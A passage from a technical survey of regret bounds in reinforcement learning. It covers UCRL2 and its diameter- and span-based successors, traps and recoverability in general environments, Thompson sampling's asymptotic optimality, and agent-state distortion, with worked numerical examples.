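1. For every state and action, count the past tries N, and compute the average reward and the share of tries that led to each next state.
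2. Around these estimates, form a confidence set of all MDPs that are still plausible. At step t, the mean reward may differ from its estimate by √(7 ln(2SAt/δ)/(2N)), and the transition probabilities may differ from theirs by a total of √(14 S ln(2At/δ)/N), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the accepted probability of failure.
3. Among all plausible MDPs and all policies, find the pair with the highest long-run average reward.
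4. Follow that policy until the agent has taken some action in some state as often during this episode as in all earlier episodes together.

The confidence sets are wide. With S = 10, A = 5 and δ = 0.01, after a million steps, the confidence set for an action tried 10,000 times includes all transition probabilities that differ from the estimates by a total of at most 0.54. Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2, so the confidence set for an action tried fewer than about 700 times excludes nothing.

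A modified form of value iteration carries out step 3 efficiently, even though the confidence set contains infinitely many MDPs. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates each state's value to the best immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. Before each update, the modified version also moves as much probability as the confidence set allows to the next state with the highest current value, taking it from those with the lowest. Step 4 keeps the number of plans small by limiting the algorithm to at most SA log₂(8T/(SA)) episodes, or about 860 in a million steps with these values of S and A.

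Planning for the best plausible case is known as optimism in the face of uncertainty. An optimistic agent either earns the best average reward, because its model is right, or goes where the model is wrong and collects the data that will correct it. This reasoning fails when the environment contains a trap, because the agent gets the data only after it is trapped. In the two-environment problem, an optimistic learner treats any untried action as a possible way to heaven.

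### Where the diameter enters the proof

With high probability, the true MDP stays in the confidence set throughout the run, except during an early period that adds little regret. The best average reward in the optimistic model, ρ̃, is then at least about as high as the true best average reward, so the regret at each step is at most about ρ̃ minus the reward the agent receives.

Value iteration assigns a value u(s) to each state. Once it has converged, the optimistic model satisfies

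ρ̃ − r̃(s) ≈ Σ p̃(s′|s) u(s′) − u(s),

where r̃ and p̃ are the optimistic rewards and transition probabilities and the sum runs over next states s′. The policy accepts a reward below the average only where the model predicts a move to a better state that makes up for it. The agent loses when the true probabilities p don't deliver this improvement. The shortfall is

Σ [p̃(s′|s) − p(s′|s)] u(s′) ≤ (total difference between p̃ and p) × (largest u − smallest u)/2.

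The diameter D enters through the last factor because the range of u is at most D. Suppose state x had a value more than D above that of state y. An agent in y could travel to x in at most D steps on average, miss at most D units of reward, and then do as well as if it had started in x. So y would be worth more than its stated value, a contradiction. The argument holds in the optimistic model because the planner can choose the true MDP, so travel between states takes no longer in the optimistic model than in the true one. With D = 100, a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities can reduce reward by up to 0.5 per step.

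It remains to add up the errors. Each one is of order √(S/N), and the sum of 1/√N over T tries, spread across SA combinations of state and action, is of order √(SAT). Multiplying by D and by √S gives D·S·√(AT). Chance variation in where the agent lands adds a term of order D√T, and each change of plan adds at most D. Both are smaller. The full theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for every starting state and every T > 1:

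regret ≤ 34·D·S·√(A·T·ln(T/δ)).

This limits the loss in the agent's actual run, so it is stronger than a bound on the average over runs.

### The lower bound, in numbers

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. For any algorithm, there is an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which its expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). This holds when there are at least ten states and ten actions, T ≥ DSA, and the diameter isn't too small relative to the number of states.

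A rough calculation gives the same expression. The regret in a bandit with k levers is about √(kT) after T steps. If an agent in an MDP needs D steps to recover from each wrong choice, it makes only about T/D such choices in T steps, and each can lose about D units of reward. With SA options to learn about, the regret is D × √(SA × T/D) = √(DSAT).

For S = 10 and A = 5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds are:

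| Diameter | Steps T | Lower bound √(DSAT) | Upper bound DS√(AT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 million | 71,000 (7% of T) | 2.2 million (more than T) |
| 100 | 100 million | 710,000 (0.7% of T) | 22 million (22% of T) |
| 1 million | 1 million | 7.1 million (more than T) | 22 billion (more than T) |

These figures only give a sense of scale, since the theorem requires more than five actions and its constant of 0.015 would reduce 71,000 to about 1,100. The constants in the upper bound, by contrast, make it larger. With δ = 0.01 and D = 100, the full upper bound guarantees nothing until it falls below T, which takes about 180 billion steps.

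In the last row, neither expression is informative, and the lower-bound theorem doesn't apply because T is smaller than DSA. If an agent needs a million steps to leave a bad state and has only a million steps in total, the bad state is effectively permanent. A trap is the limit of this case as D goes to infinity, where no T is large enough.

### From diameter to span

The proof uses the diameter D only to bound the range, or span, of the values u, and in many MDPs the true span is much smaller. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2009) made the planner favour policies with a small span. If the true span is at most H, their regret bound is of order H·S·√(AT). In the rooms with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the bound has a factor of 100 instead of 1,000. It also covers weakly communicating MDPs, where D can be infinite.

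REGAL requires the learner to know H in advance, and nobody has found an efficient way to carry out its planning step. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) solved the planning problem with an algorithm called SCAL, whose regret is of order H·√(ΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. But SCAL still requires the learner to know H, which is a lot to know about an unfamiliar environment because it amounts to a limit on how much any starting position can be worth.

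Boone and Zhang removed the need for H in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024). Their algorithm is efficient, and for large T its regret is of order √(span × SAT). This is the best possible rate, because the lower bound of √(DSAT) implies one of √(span × SAT). The difficulty is how large T has to be. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, point out that the bound contains a second term, which grows almost as fast as the first and dominates until T reaches span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰ × A²⁰. Their own algorithm reaches the best rate much earlier. For a span of 10, ten states and five actions, again without constants and logarithms:

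| Algorithm | Must the learner know the span? | Steps until the bound reaches the best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boone and Zhang | No | about 10⁶⁴ |
| Zamir and colleagues | No | 500,000 |
| Zamir and colleagues | Yes | 50,000 |

Some of the difference between the last two rows is unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that without prior knowledge, no algorithm can have additional terms smaller than the order of span² × SA. With prior knowledge, their algorithm's additional terms are of order span × S²A. For a span of 1,000 and the same S and A, these terms are 50 million without prior knowledge and 500,000 with it, so a learner that doesn't know how much its position can matter must incur at least a hundred times more regret before the best rate applies.

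Their bound also adapts to how random the environment is. The leading term is √(Var × SA), where Var is the sum, along the agent's path, of the variance in the next state's value. Var is never much more than span × T, which recovers the worst-case rate. If every action has a fixed result, Var is zero and only the additional terms remain. In a communicating MDP of this kind with ten states, the agent can get from any state to any other in at most nine steps, so the span is at most 9. With five actions and prior knowledge of the span, the bound is about 450, apart from constants and logarithms, whether the run lasts a hundred thousand steps or a billion.

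The proof starts from Liu and Su's discounted regret, which makes the comparison from the learner's state and so stays small even for a learner in hell. Zamir and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 − 1/T. In a weakly communicating MDP, the discounted values of any two states then differ by at most twice the span. Multiplying these values by 1/T gives a benchmark at each step that is within 2 × span/T of the best long-run average. Over T steps, the discounted regret therefore differs from the regret against the best long-run average by at most 2 × span, so a bound on the first gives a bound on the second. This step fails with heaven and hell because the discounted values of the two states differ by T.

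### When some states are unreachable

An MDP model of an environment often includes states that can't occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives the example of a simulated taxi whose states combine the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. The taxi can't reach 100 of the 500 combinations from any permitted starting point. These states don't affect what the taxi can do, but they make the diameter infinite.

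Unreachable states make UCRL2's regret grow linearly. The algorithm assigns the highest possible reward to a state it has never visited, and a small probability of reaching that state from wherever the data don't yet rule it out, so it keeps trying to reach it. Knowing the span prevents this, because a state with such a high reward and such a small chance of being reached would make the span of the optimistic model too large.

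Fruit and his co-authors propose TUCRL, which needs no such knowledge. At step t, if the agent has tried an action in some state more than about √(t/(SA)) times without reaching a new state, the algorithm assumes that this action can't lead to one. With ten states, five actions and a million steps, the threshold is 141 tries. The threshold rises over time, so the algorithm occasionally reconsiders actions in case it ruled them out too early. It spends at most 2√(SAT) + 2SA steps on poorly explored actions, or about 14,000 in this example if all ten states are reachable. The full regret bound is again of order √T and depends on the diameter of the reachable part alone.

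In the taxi simulation, the older algorithm's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL's levelled off. When the experimenters removed the 100 impossible states, the two did about equally well, and SCAL beat both because it had a bound on the span. They ran the taxi tests with confidence intervals cut to a hundredth of their theoretical width, so the results support the idea behind TUCRL but don't test the algorithm that the theorem covers.

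A learner that can't rule out unreachable states incurs extra regret that no algorithm can avoid. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives nothing but leads with an unknown probability p to a state that gives 1 per step. If p is zero, every try of the second action loses 1/2. If p is 1/100, the learner needs about 100 tries to find the better state, and until then it loses about half the available reward. A learner that allows itself √T tries in T steps gets to 100 after 10,000 steps. One that allows itself only ln T tries, to keep its regret logarithmic when p is zero, needs e¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10⁴³. Fruit and his co-authors prove that, without prior knowledge, no algorithm can have logarithmic regret when p is zero and also learn within a reasonable time whenever p is positive.

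### What survives in multichain MDPs

The results for TUCRL extend to multichain MDPs if the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. The comparator is then the best average reward obtainable from that starting state. The MDP may contain any number of separate regions with better or worse rewards, as long as the agent never enters them.

Under this condition, the theorem covers multichain MDPs only when the agent can't reach their irreversible parts. It doesn't apply to heaven and hell, where the agent can get from the start to hell but can't get back. Fruit and his co-authors justify the condition by noting that tasks with resets meet it, as a simulated taxi task does.

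*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) uses multichain MDPs to model irreversible actions. It adds a reset action that the agent can choose, and measures an algorithm's safety during learning by the number of resets it uses. The agent should therefore use few resets, whereas the episodic setting provides one automatically after every H steps. Counting resets is sensible for a robot that an engineer can set upright again, but it does not apply where a reset is impossible.

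### Quasi-traps and hitting costs

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, objects that even without traps, the worst possible mistake determines the entire guarantee in bounds like these, whether they use the diameter, the span or the mixing time. She calls damaging but reversible mistakes "quasi-traps" because they are no different from real traps over a short enough period.

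Suppose a building has a diameter of 100, and a lever is added that locks the agent in a cupboard for a million steps on average. The diameter rises to about a million and UCRL2's bound becomes 10,000 times larger, although every other mistake loses only as much reward as before. Over a billion steps, a learner that pulled the lever once and never again would lose about a million units to it, or 0.1% of the maximum. UCRL2's bound is far above a billion, so it guarantees nothing. If the cupboard pays no reward while the rest of the building pays well, the span is also about a million, and the newer bounds grow too. The bound from Zamir and colleagues for a known span includes a term of order Γ × span × SA. With ten states, five actions and two possible results per action, that term is 100 million, because it applies the span to every state-action pair and not only to the lever.

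The lower bound doesn't answer this objection, because it shows only that for each algorithm some MDP with a given diameter is hard, not how hard this particular building is. But a learner that knows nothing about levers has no reason to avoid this one, so some of the loss is real.

One refinement is to measure the cost of a trip instead of its length. Dai and Walter did this in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019). For rewards of at most 1, the maximum expected hitting cost is

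max over pairs of different states s, s′ of [min over policies of the expected sum of (1 − reward) on the way from s to s′].

The maximum expected hitting cost can replace the diameter D in the proof for UCRL2, because the argument about the range of u depends only on how much reward the agent misses on the way from one state to another. It always lies between the span and the diameter. In the rooms with rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the span is 100, the diameter is 1,000, and the maximum expected hitting cost is 500, since the agent misses 0.5 per step for 1,000 steps while it tries to leave room A.

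Dai uses this measure to explain why reward shaping can speed up learning. In potential-based shaping, an expert assigns a score to each state, and the agent receives a bonus for moving to a higher score and an equal penalty for moving back. The bonuses and penalties cancel around any loop, so the best policy stays the same, but the expected hitting cost between two states can change. Dai found that shaping can change the maximum expected hitting cost by at most a factor of two. The possible reduction is smaller in the two rooms, where the expected hitting cost is 500 from A to B and 400 back. Shaping can't change the round-trip total of 900, so an expert could lower the 500 to 450 at best.

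In the lever example, spending a million steps in the cupboard loses the full million in reward if the cupboard gives nothing, but only 10,000 if it gives 0.99 per step, and the bound improves accordingly. The hitting cost distinguishes mistakes that take a long time to undo from mistakes that lose a lot of reward, but it is still a maximum over all pairs of states, so Kosoy's objection also applies to it.

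She suggests looking at how far the agent strays from the best policy's path, and counting only the high-loss departures that the agent is likely to meet along it. A learner would be optimistic about uncertainties it can resolve with little loss of reward and pessimistic about those that would lose it a lot. It would leave the lever alone until it had evidence from safer actions, an approach she calls an expanding safety envelope. This requires some prior knowledge of which actions are safe, and UCRL2 and its successors don't assume any.

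## Recoverability in environments that need not be Markov

UCRL2 and its successors need a list of states, and their guarantees depend on how long it takes to get from one state to another. Neither idea applies in an environment where what happens next may depend on the entire history, because the history grows at every step and the agent is never in the same situation twice. But the agent may still regain its prospects of reward after a mistake. Marcus Hutter and several co-authors built a theory of learning on this possibility of recovery. The theory covers almost any environment that one can describe precisely, but it gives no limit on how long learning takes.

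### Countable classes

The learner starts with a class of possible environments, which must be countable and include the true one. The usual choice is the class of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which the agent earns 1 for correctly labelling the current step number "prime" or "composite", and 0 otherwise. No finite-state MDP behaves like this.

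Whether the class of environments is countable matters even when mistakes have no lasting effects. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, consider a learner that guesses the next symbol of a fixed sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess. The class of all infinite sequences is uncountable, and for every deterministic learner it contains a sequence on which every guess is wrong.

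Most of the results below use discounted reward. The value of a policy π after a history h, at step t, is

V^π(h) = (1/Γ_t) × E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …],

where γ_t is the weight of step t and Γ_t is the sum of all weights from step t on. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1, however late the step. V*(h) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from h.

### Self-optimizing policies and value-stability

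In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter (2002) calls a policy self-optimizing for a class of environments if its average reward approaches the best possible average in every environment of the class. He proves that if any policy is self-optimizing for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected reward averaged over the class, with each environment weighted by its prior probability.

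To prove this, suppose some policy has a regret of at most 10 in every environment over a given number of steps. Its average regret, weighted by the prior, is then also at most 10. The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes the weighted average reward, so its weighted average regret is no higher. If the true environment has a prior probability of 1/100, the regret there has a weight of 1/100 in the average, so it is at most 1,000.

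This leaves the question of which classes allow any policy to succeed. Hutter's example is the class of MDPs in which at least one policy keeps visiting every state. He calls them ergodic, although the usual definition requires this of every policy. With a million steps, a learner can act at random for 10,000 of them and then follow the best policy for the model it has estimated. The random phase loses at most 1% of the reward, and the estimates have errors of order 1/√10,000, which is also 1%. For m steps, the average loss is of order m^(−1/3), with a constant that depends on the MDP.

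For discounted reward, Hutter's result requires an effective horizon that grows without limit. A learner could then forget everything at any step and explore the MDP from scratch, using a shrinking share of the horizon. Leike points out that this restart is essential to the theorem, because the exploring policies must do well from the histories that the Bayesian learner produces, not just from their own.

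If the horizon stays bounded, exploring always sacrifices a fixed share of the value, and a Bayesian learner may stop exploring too soon. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either gives 0 forever, or gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The learner has a discount factor of 0.9 and assigns the two cases equal prior probability. Once it has tried the second action at step 100 and received 0, it assigns probability 1/103 to that action ever giving 1. Another try would almost certainly lose 0.05 in value, for a 1-in-103 chance of gaining at most 0.5. So the learner never tries again, and if the second action starts to give 1 at step 1,000, the learner loses 1/2 per step from then on, even though nothing in this environment is irreversible.

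Ryabko and Hutter looked for a condition that covers more than MDPs. They call an environment value-stable if an agent that has acted badly for k steps can switch to good behaviour and catch up with an agent that acted optimally all along, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. They prove that every countable class of value-stable environments has a self-optimizing policy.

Their simplest illustration is an endless row of levers. The first gives a reward of 1, the others give nothing, and moving to the next lever takes one step. The environment is value-stable if a single action brings the agent back to the first lever. It isn't if the agent has to walk back one lever at a time, because 1,000 steps in the wrong direction then take another 1,000 to undo.

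A second example shows that such slow recovery can make learning impossible. I scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. Action a always gives 1/2. Action b gives 0, but in some environments of the class it starts to give 1 once the learner has chosen b more times in a row than it has chosen a so far. This happens only if the learner has already chosen a at least s times, where s is unknown. A learner that has chosen action a 1,000 times must choose b 1,001 times in a row to find out whether s is at most 1,000. If b still gives 0, the learner's average reward has fallen from 1/2 to 1/4 or less. The learner can never rule out a larger s, so it must either repeat the test forever, for longer each time, or risk missing the higher reward.

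However, value-stability isn't necessary for learning. If the learner knows that b will eventually yield reward, a self-optimizing policy exists, although recovery is as slow as before.

Ryabko and Hutter also lower the benchmark for environments with traps. They replace the best average reward with the highest average that remains achievable after every possible history. If the worst trap still allows an average of 0.3, a learner can guarantee about 0.3 in the long run, under a condition similar to value-stability. In the two-environment problem, this benchmark is 0, so every learner meets it.

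### The recoverability assumption

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, state a condition for discounted reward. Let π* be the policy that maximizes discounted reward in the environment, and let h_t be the history before step t. The environment is recoverable if

the largest value, over all policies π, of |E_{π*}[V*(h_t)] − E_π[V*(h_t)]| goes to 0 as t → ∞.

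The first term describes an agent that has followed π* from the start. The second describes an agent that has followed π, possibly the worst policy, and switches to π* at step t. Recoverability means that the late switch regains nearly all the value. In the environment with heaven and hell, the first term is 1 and the second can be 0 at every step, so the difference never shrinks.

Recoverability requires only that the optimal policy can recover, while ergodicity is a condition on policies in general. The two rooms with the actions "stay" and "switch" aren't ergodic, but they can be recoverable because an agent can leave the worse room.

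Recoverability depends on the discount function as well as the environment. Suppose a mistake costs an agent the next 10 steps of reward, after which everything is as before. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps carry 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, of the remaining weight, whenever the mistake happens. Leike and colleagues also consider the weights exp(−√t)/√t, for which Γ_t is about 2·exp(−√t). The effective horizon then grows with time:

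| Step t | Value lost, discount factor 0.99 | Steps with 99% of the weight | Value lost, weights exp(−√t)/√t | Steps with 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.6% | 459 | 39% | about 110 |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 459 | 4.9% | about 940 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.6% | 459 | 0.5% | about 9,200 |

If an agent can always make this mistake, the environment is recoverable under the second discount function but not under the first. More generally, Leike and colleagues note that every finite weakly communicating MDP is recoverable when the horizon grows without limit, even if the agent can't observe the state fully. Under geometric discounting, the agent would have to recover faster and faster.

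A fixed horizon can also make the discounted optimum a poor guide to total reward. For example, an agent may earn 1/2 per step where it is but be able to earn 1 per step elsewhere after 100 steps without reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the journey is worth 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so the optimal discounted policy never leaves. Its regret over T steps is T/2 − 100, which is linear. The definition excludes this case, because an agent that has made the journey has a value of 1, while π* has a value of only 1/2. Under the weights exp(−√t)/√t, the horizon grows, and after a little over 5,000 steps it is long enough that the optimal policy makes the journey.

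A growing horizon can still be too short for a slow recovery. If undoing t wrong steps takes t^0.9 steps, the environment is value-stable, but at step 1,000,000 recovery would take about 250,000 steps, far longer than a horizon of 9,200. Such an environment is recoverable only if the horizon grows faster than t^0.9.

### Forms of asymptotic optimality

Recoverability is a property of the environment, but a regret guarantee also requires a learner that finds good behaviour. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment of the class, the gap V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) goes to zero on the histories that π produces, so π is compared with the optimal policy from the learner's state. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined the strong and weak forms of asymptotic optimality in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, and Leike and colleagues added the form in mean.

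| Form | What goes to zero | Costly mistakes it allows forever |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The gap, with probability 1 | None |
| In mean | The expected gap | Those whose probability goes to zero |
| Weak | The average gap over all steps so far, with probability 1 | Those that take up a vanishing share of the steps |

The strong form implies both of the others, but neither of those implies the other.

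Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. Choosing "down" 29 times in a row loses about a quarter of the value, so a strongly optimal policy must stop doing so after some step N. A second environment is identical until step N, but after that, 29 consecutive choices of "down" unlock a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never makes those 29 choices, so it receives 1/2 forever, when it could have had a value of about 0.75.

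If a policy explores at random, such a step N may not exist. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. The paper leaves open whether any agent can achieve this with an unbounded horizon, the case where recoverability is easiest to satisfy. The regret theorem below needs only optimality in mean.

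### Thompson sampling

Leike and colleagues prove optimality in mean for a version of Thompson sampling that draws environments from the class according to their current probabilities. The agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that covers all but a certain share of the remaining discount weight, and this share shrinks towards zero over time.

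Following each policy for a full horizon gives the agent time to carry out plans whose reward comes late, such as choosing "down" 29 times.

Leike gives an intuition for why this works. If the agent draws an environment that predicts more reward than the true one can deliver, it follows that environment's best policy, receives less reward than predicted and lowers the environment's probability. An environment that predicts too little reward is harder to rule out, because its best policy may produce exactly the rewards it predicts. But the agent also keeps drawing environments whose best policies do well in the true environment, and the unexpectedly high rewards then lower the probability of the pessimistic ones.

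Bad luck can look like a bad environment, so the full proof uses a different argument, based on two facts about Bayesian learning. The probability of the true environment never goes to zero, and for the environments that remain probable, predictions about the consequences of the agent's own behaviour converge to those of the true environment.

The proof then extends this agreement to the policies that the agent might draw. Suppose an environment ρ keeps a probability of at least 0.1. The agent then draws it twice in a row with a probability of at least 0.01, and two draws cover a full horizon from any step within the first. So if the probabilities of some event in ρ and in the true environment differed by 0.05 under ρ's best policy, they would differ by at least 0.0005 under the agent's actual behaviour. The difference under the agent's behaviour vanishes, and the difference under ρ's best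 policy is at most 100 times larger, so it vanishes too. The same argument applies to the true environment's best policy.

Suppose the best policy for ρ and the best policy for the true environment each have values in the two environments that differ by at most 0.01. The truly best policy is then worth at most 0.01 less in ρ than in the true environment. The best policy for ρ is worth at least as much in ρ as the truly best policy, and at most 0.01 less in the true environment than in ρ. The agent therefore loses at most 0.02 in value by following the best policy for ρ instead of the truly best policy.

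Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives a reward of 1/2 per step at home, but must occasionally take two unrewarded steps in one direction to test whether they now lead somewhere better. If the path is still closed, the agent would do best to turn back after the first step, but it has committed to the second. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value at that point is at least 0.005 below the optimal value. This happens infinitely often, though the probability of it happening at any given step goes to zero.

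### From asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret

The main theorem of Leike and colleagues connects this comparison from the learner's state with regret measured from the start. Suppose the environment is recoverable and the learner is asymptotically optimal in mean. Suppose also that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. Then the learner's undiscounted regret is sublinear.

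To see why, take any comparator c, running alone from step 1. For late enough t:

1. By recoverability, the best value available to c is nearly the same as the best value available to the learner, although they have different histories.
2. The comparator earns at most the best value available to it.
3. By optimality in mean, the learner earns nearly the best value available to it.

So from some step t₀ on, which is the same for every comparator, the comparator's expected discounted reward along its own trajectory exceeds the learner's by at most a small ε. Without recoverability, the first step of the argument fails, because a learner in hell can match the best policy available there while the comparator is in heaven.

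It remains to remove the discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward at step k has a weight of 0.01 in the value at step k, 0.0099 in the value one step earlier, and so on. These weights add up to nearly 1, so adding the values at all steps gives approximately the undiscounted total. Other discount functions require unequal weights, which the three conditions keep under control. The result is

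regret over m steps ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + ((1+ε)/(1−ε)) × H_m(ε),

where H_m(ε) is the number of steps after step m that carry all but a share ε of the remaining weight. Suppose ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, with the weights exp(−√t)/√t. Over a million steps, the three terms are 10,000, 9,900 and about 9,400, or 2.9% of m in total. Over 100 million steps, the total is 1.1%. It approaches 1% as m grows, and since the argument works for every ε, the average regret goes to zero.

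The conditions on the discount function exclude learners that neglect part of their reward. If every even-numbered step has zero weight, an asymptotically optimal policy can forgo all the reward at those steps and have regret T/2. The same can happen if the even steps have positive weights that become negligible relative to the weights of the neighbouring odd steps.

For the condition on the horizon, Leike and colleagues describe a horizon that grows in proportion to t and a policy that repeatedly spends a fixed fraction of it exploring. This case is less convincing, because such exploration would also lose a fixed fraction of the discounted value, which optimality in mean rules out unless the probability of exploring shrinks. The theorem does fail when the horizon grows faster. Suppose a bandit has levers that give rewards of 0 and 1, and the discount weights are 1/(t·ln²t). A policy that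 pulls the 0 lever from step 10⁶ to step 2 × 10⁶ loses only about 5% of its value at the start of that stretch. If it does so again from 10¹² to 2 × 10¹², it loses about 2.4%. If it keeps squaring the starting point, it remains asymptotically optimal, yet at the end of every stretch it has lost at least half of all the reward available so far.

The converse of the theorem is false. The bandit policy that pulls the worthless lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has logarithmic regret, but it isn't asymptotically optimal in mean. Under geometric discounting, each bad pull creates a gap of at least 1 − γ, and these pulls happen at steps fixed in advance, so the expected gap doesn't go to zero.

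None of these guarantees for general classes comes with a convergence rate. The theorem ensures that t₀ exists, but its value may depend on the environment and the prior, and the learner can't calculate it. The difficulty shows in a version of Hutter's example of a single rewarded output among many, where the output is a password that the learner enters digit by digit. Regret is sublinear for every password, but if passwords can have any length, no single sublinear bound covers all of them. Leike and colleagues think finite guarantees are probably impossible in such a general setting without further assumptions. UCRL2's bound, by contrast, can be calculated for any T once the diameter and the numbers of states and actions are known.

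### Why an asymptotically optimal agent tries everything

Lattimore and Hutter noted that an agent counts as optimal if it walks into an inescapable hell. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore traps, since they might contain high rewards. Cohen and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim.

The theorem concerns agents that are strongly optimal in all computable environments. It assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value doesn't repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 1. Then, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of k steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. The event of interest is the agent's destruction, which can be left undefined.

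The proof uses a lemma that the agent tries every computable plan infinitely often, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it tried some plan only five times. Another computable environment behaves like the true one until the sixth try, and then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes the sixth try, so it can't distinguish the two environments. In the second environment, a value of 1 was always attainable, but the agent's value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish, which contradicts strong optimality.

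If each try has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 tries and about a 1-in-22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Its chance of survival approaches zero as the number of tries grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, about situations that occur in a positive share of all steps. They count Thompson sampling among these agents, but Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean and left open whether it is weakly optimal.

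The word "inaccessible" covers several outcomes. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can no longer destroy itself as incapacitated, by analogy with a patient who isn't allowed a pen. They concede that this description doesn't fit a chess program, which never had the ability. An event also becomes inaccessible if the danger at each opportunity shrinks towards zero, for example because somebody keeps improving the safety equipment. The theorem applies to every event, so the agent must also bring about every desirable event that remains accessible.

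The theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed, and this may happen long after any period that matters. It also does not cover an agent that can rule out some environments in advance. The proof requires the agent to take seriously the possibility that a sixth jump off a cliff leads to paradise when the first five did not, but an agent with sensible prior knowledge could dismiss that possibility.

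The theorem is compatible with sublinear regret in recoverable environments, because no accessible event there can permanently remove a fixed share of the best possible value. In other environments, the requirement of asymptotic optimality itself endangers the agent. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life.

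## Competing with policies that can be evaluated in limited time

The theory of recoverable environments gives no bound on how long learning takes, and UCRL2's bound grows with the number of states, which is practically infinite in an environment like the Web. Dong and colleagues derive a bound that can be calculated without counting the environment's states, by requiring the learner to compete only with policies whose average reward becomes apparent within a limited time.

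### What the agent forgets

The agent condenses its history into one of S internal states, called agent states. A fixed rule, chosen by the designer, computes the next agent state from the current one, the last action and the new observation. For example, an agent that plays video games might use the last few frames as its agent state. The environment need not be an MDP, and what happens next may depend on parts of the history that the agent state leaves out.

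Distortion measures the harm from treating different histories as the same. Let Q*(h, a) be the best discounted reward obtainable after history h if the next action is a. The distortion is

Δ = the maximum, over agent states s and actions a, of [largest Q*(h, a) − smallest Q*(h, a)],

where h ranges over all histories that lead to s. It is zero if the agent state contains everything needed to predict the value of each action. Distortion depends on the discount factor γ, and the bounds below use its largest value over a range of discount factors up to 1.

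Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, and 0 otherwise. An agent with a single internal state doesn't remember its previous action. The same action is worth exactly 1 more after some histories than after others, because the previous action affects the immediate reward but not the rewards the agent can get later, so the distortion is 1. The best policy alternates between two actions and gets 1 per step, while a deterministic policy with one internal state repeats the same action and gets 0.

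Dong and colleagues use this example to show that forgetting can reduce average reward by as much as the distortion. They consider only deterministic policies, but an agent that flipped a coin at each step would earn an average reward of 1/2. Adding the last action to the agent state would eliminate the distortion.

### Averaging time

Let λ_π be the long-run average reward of a policy π, and λ_π(h, T) its expected average over T steps if it takes over after history h. The averaging time of π is the smallest number τ_π for which

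|λ_π(h, T) − λ_π| ≤ τ_π / T for every history h and every T.

In other words, the policy's expected total reward over any period is within τ_π of the period's length times the policy's long-run average reward, whatever the starting state.

In the earlier example, rooms A and B give rewards of 0 and 1 per step, and each attempt to change rooms succeeds with probability 1/1,000. For an optimal policy, the averaging time is essentially the span, so it is 1,000 for "go to B and stay". A policy that tries to change rooms at every step is worse, with a long-run average of only 1/2, but it is quicker to evaluate because its averaging time is about 250. The policy "never change rooms" has an infinite averaging time, since it averages 0 from A and 1 from B.

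The agent learns discounted values, but its regret concerns average reward. A lemma connects the two:

|V_π(h) − λ_π/(1−γ)| ≤ τ_π for every history h,

where V_π(h) is the discounted reward of π after h. With γ = 0.99, a long-run average of 0.7 and an averaging time of 10, the discounted value lies between 60 and 80 after every history.

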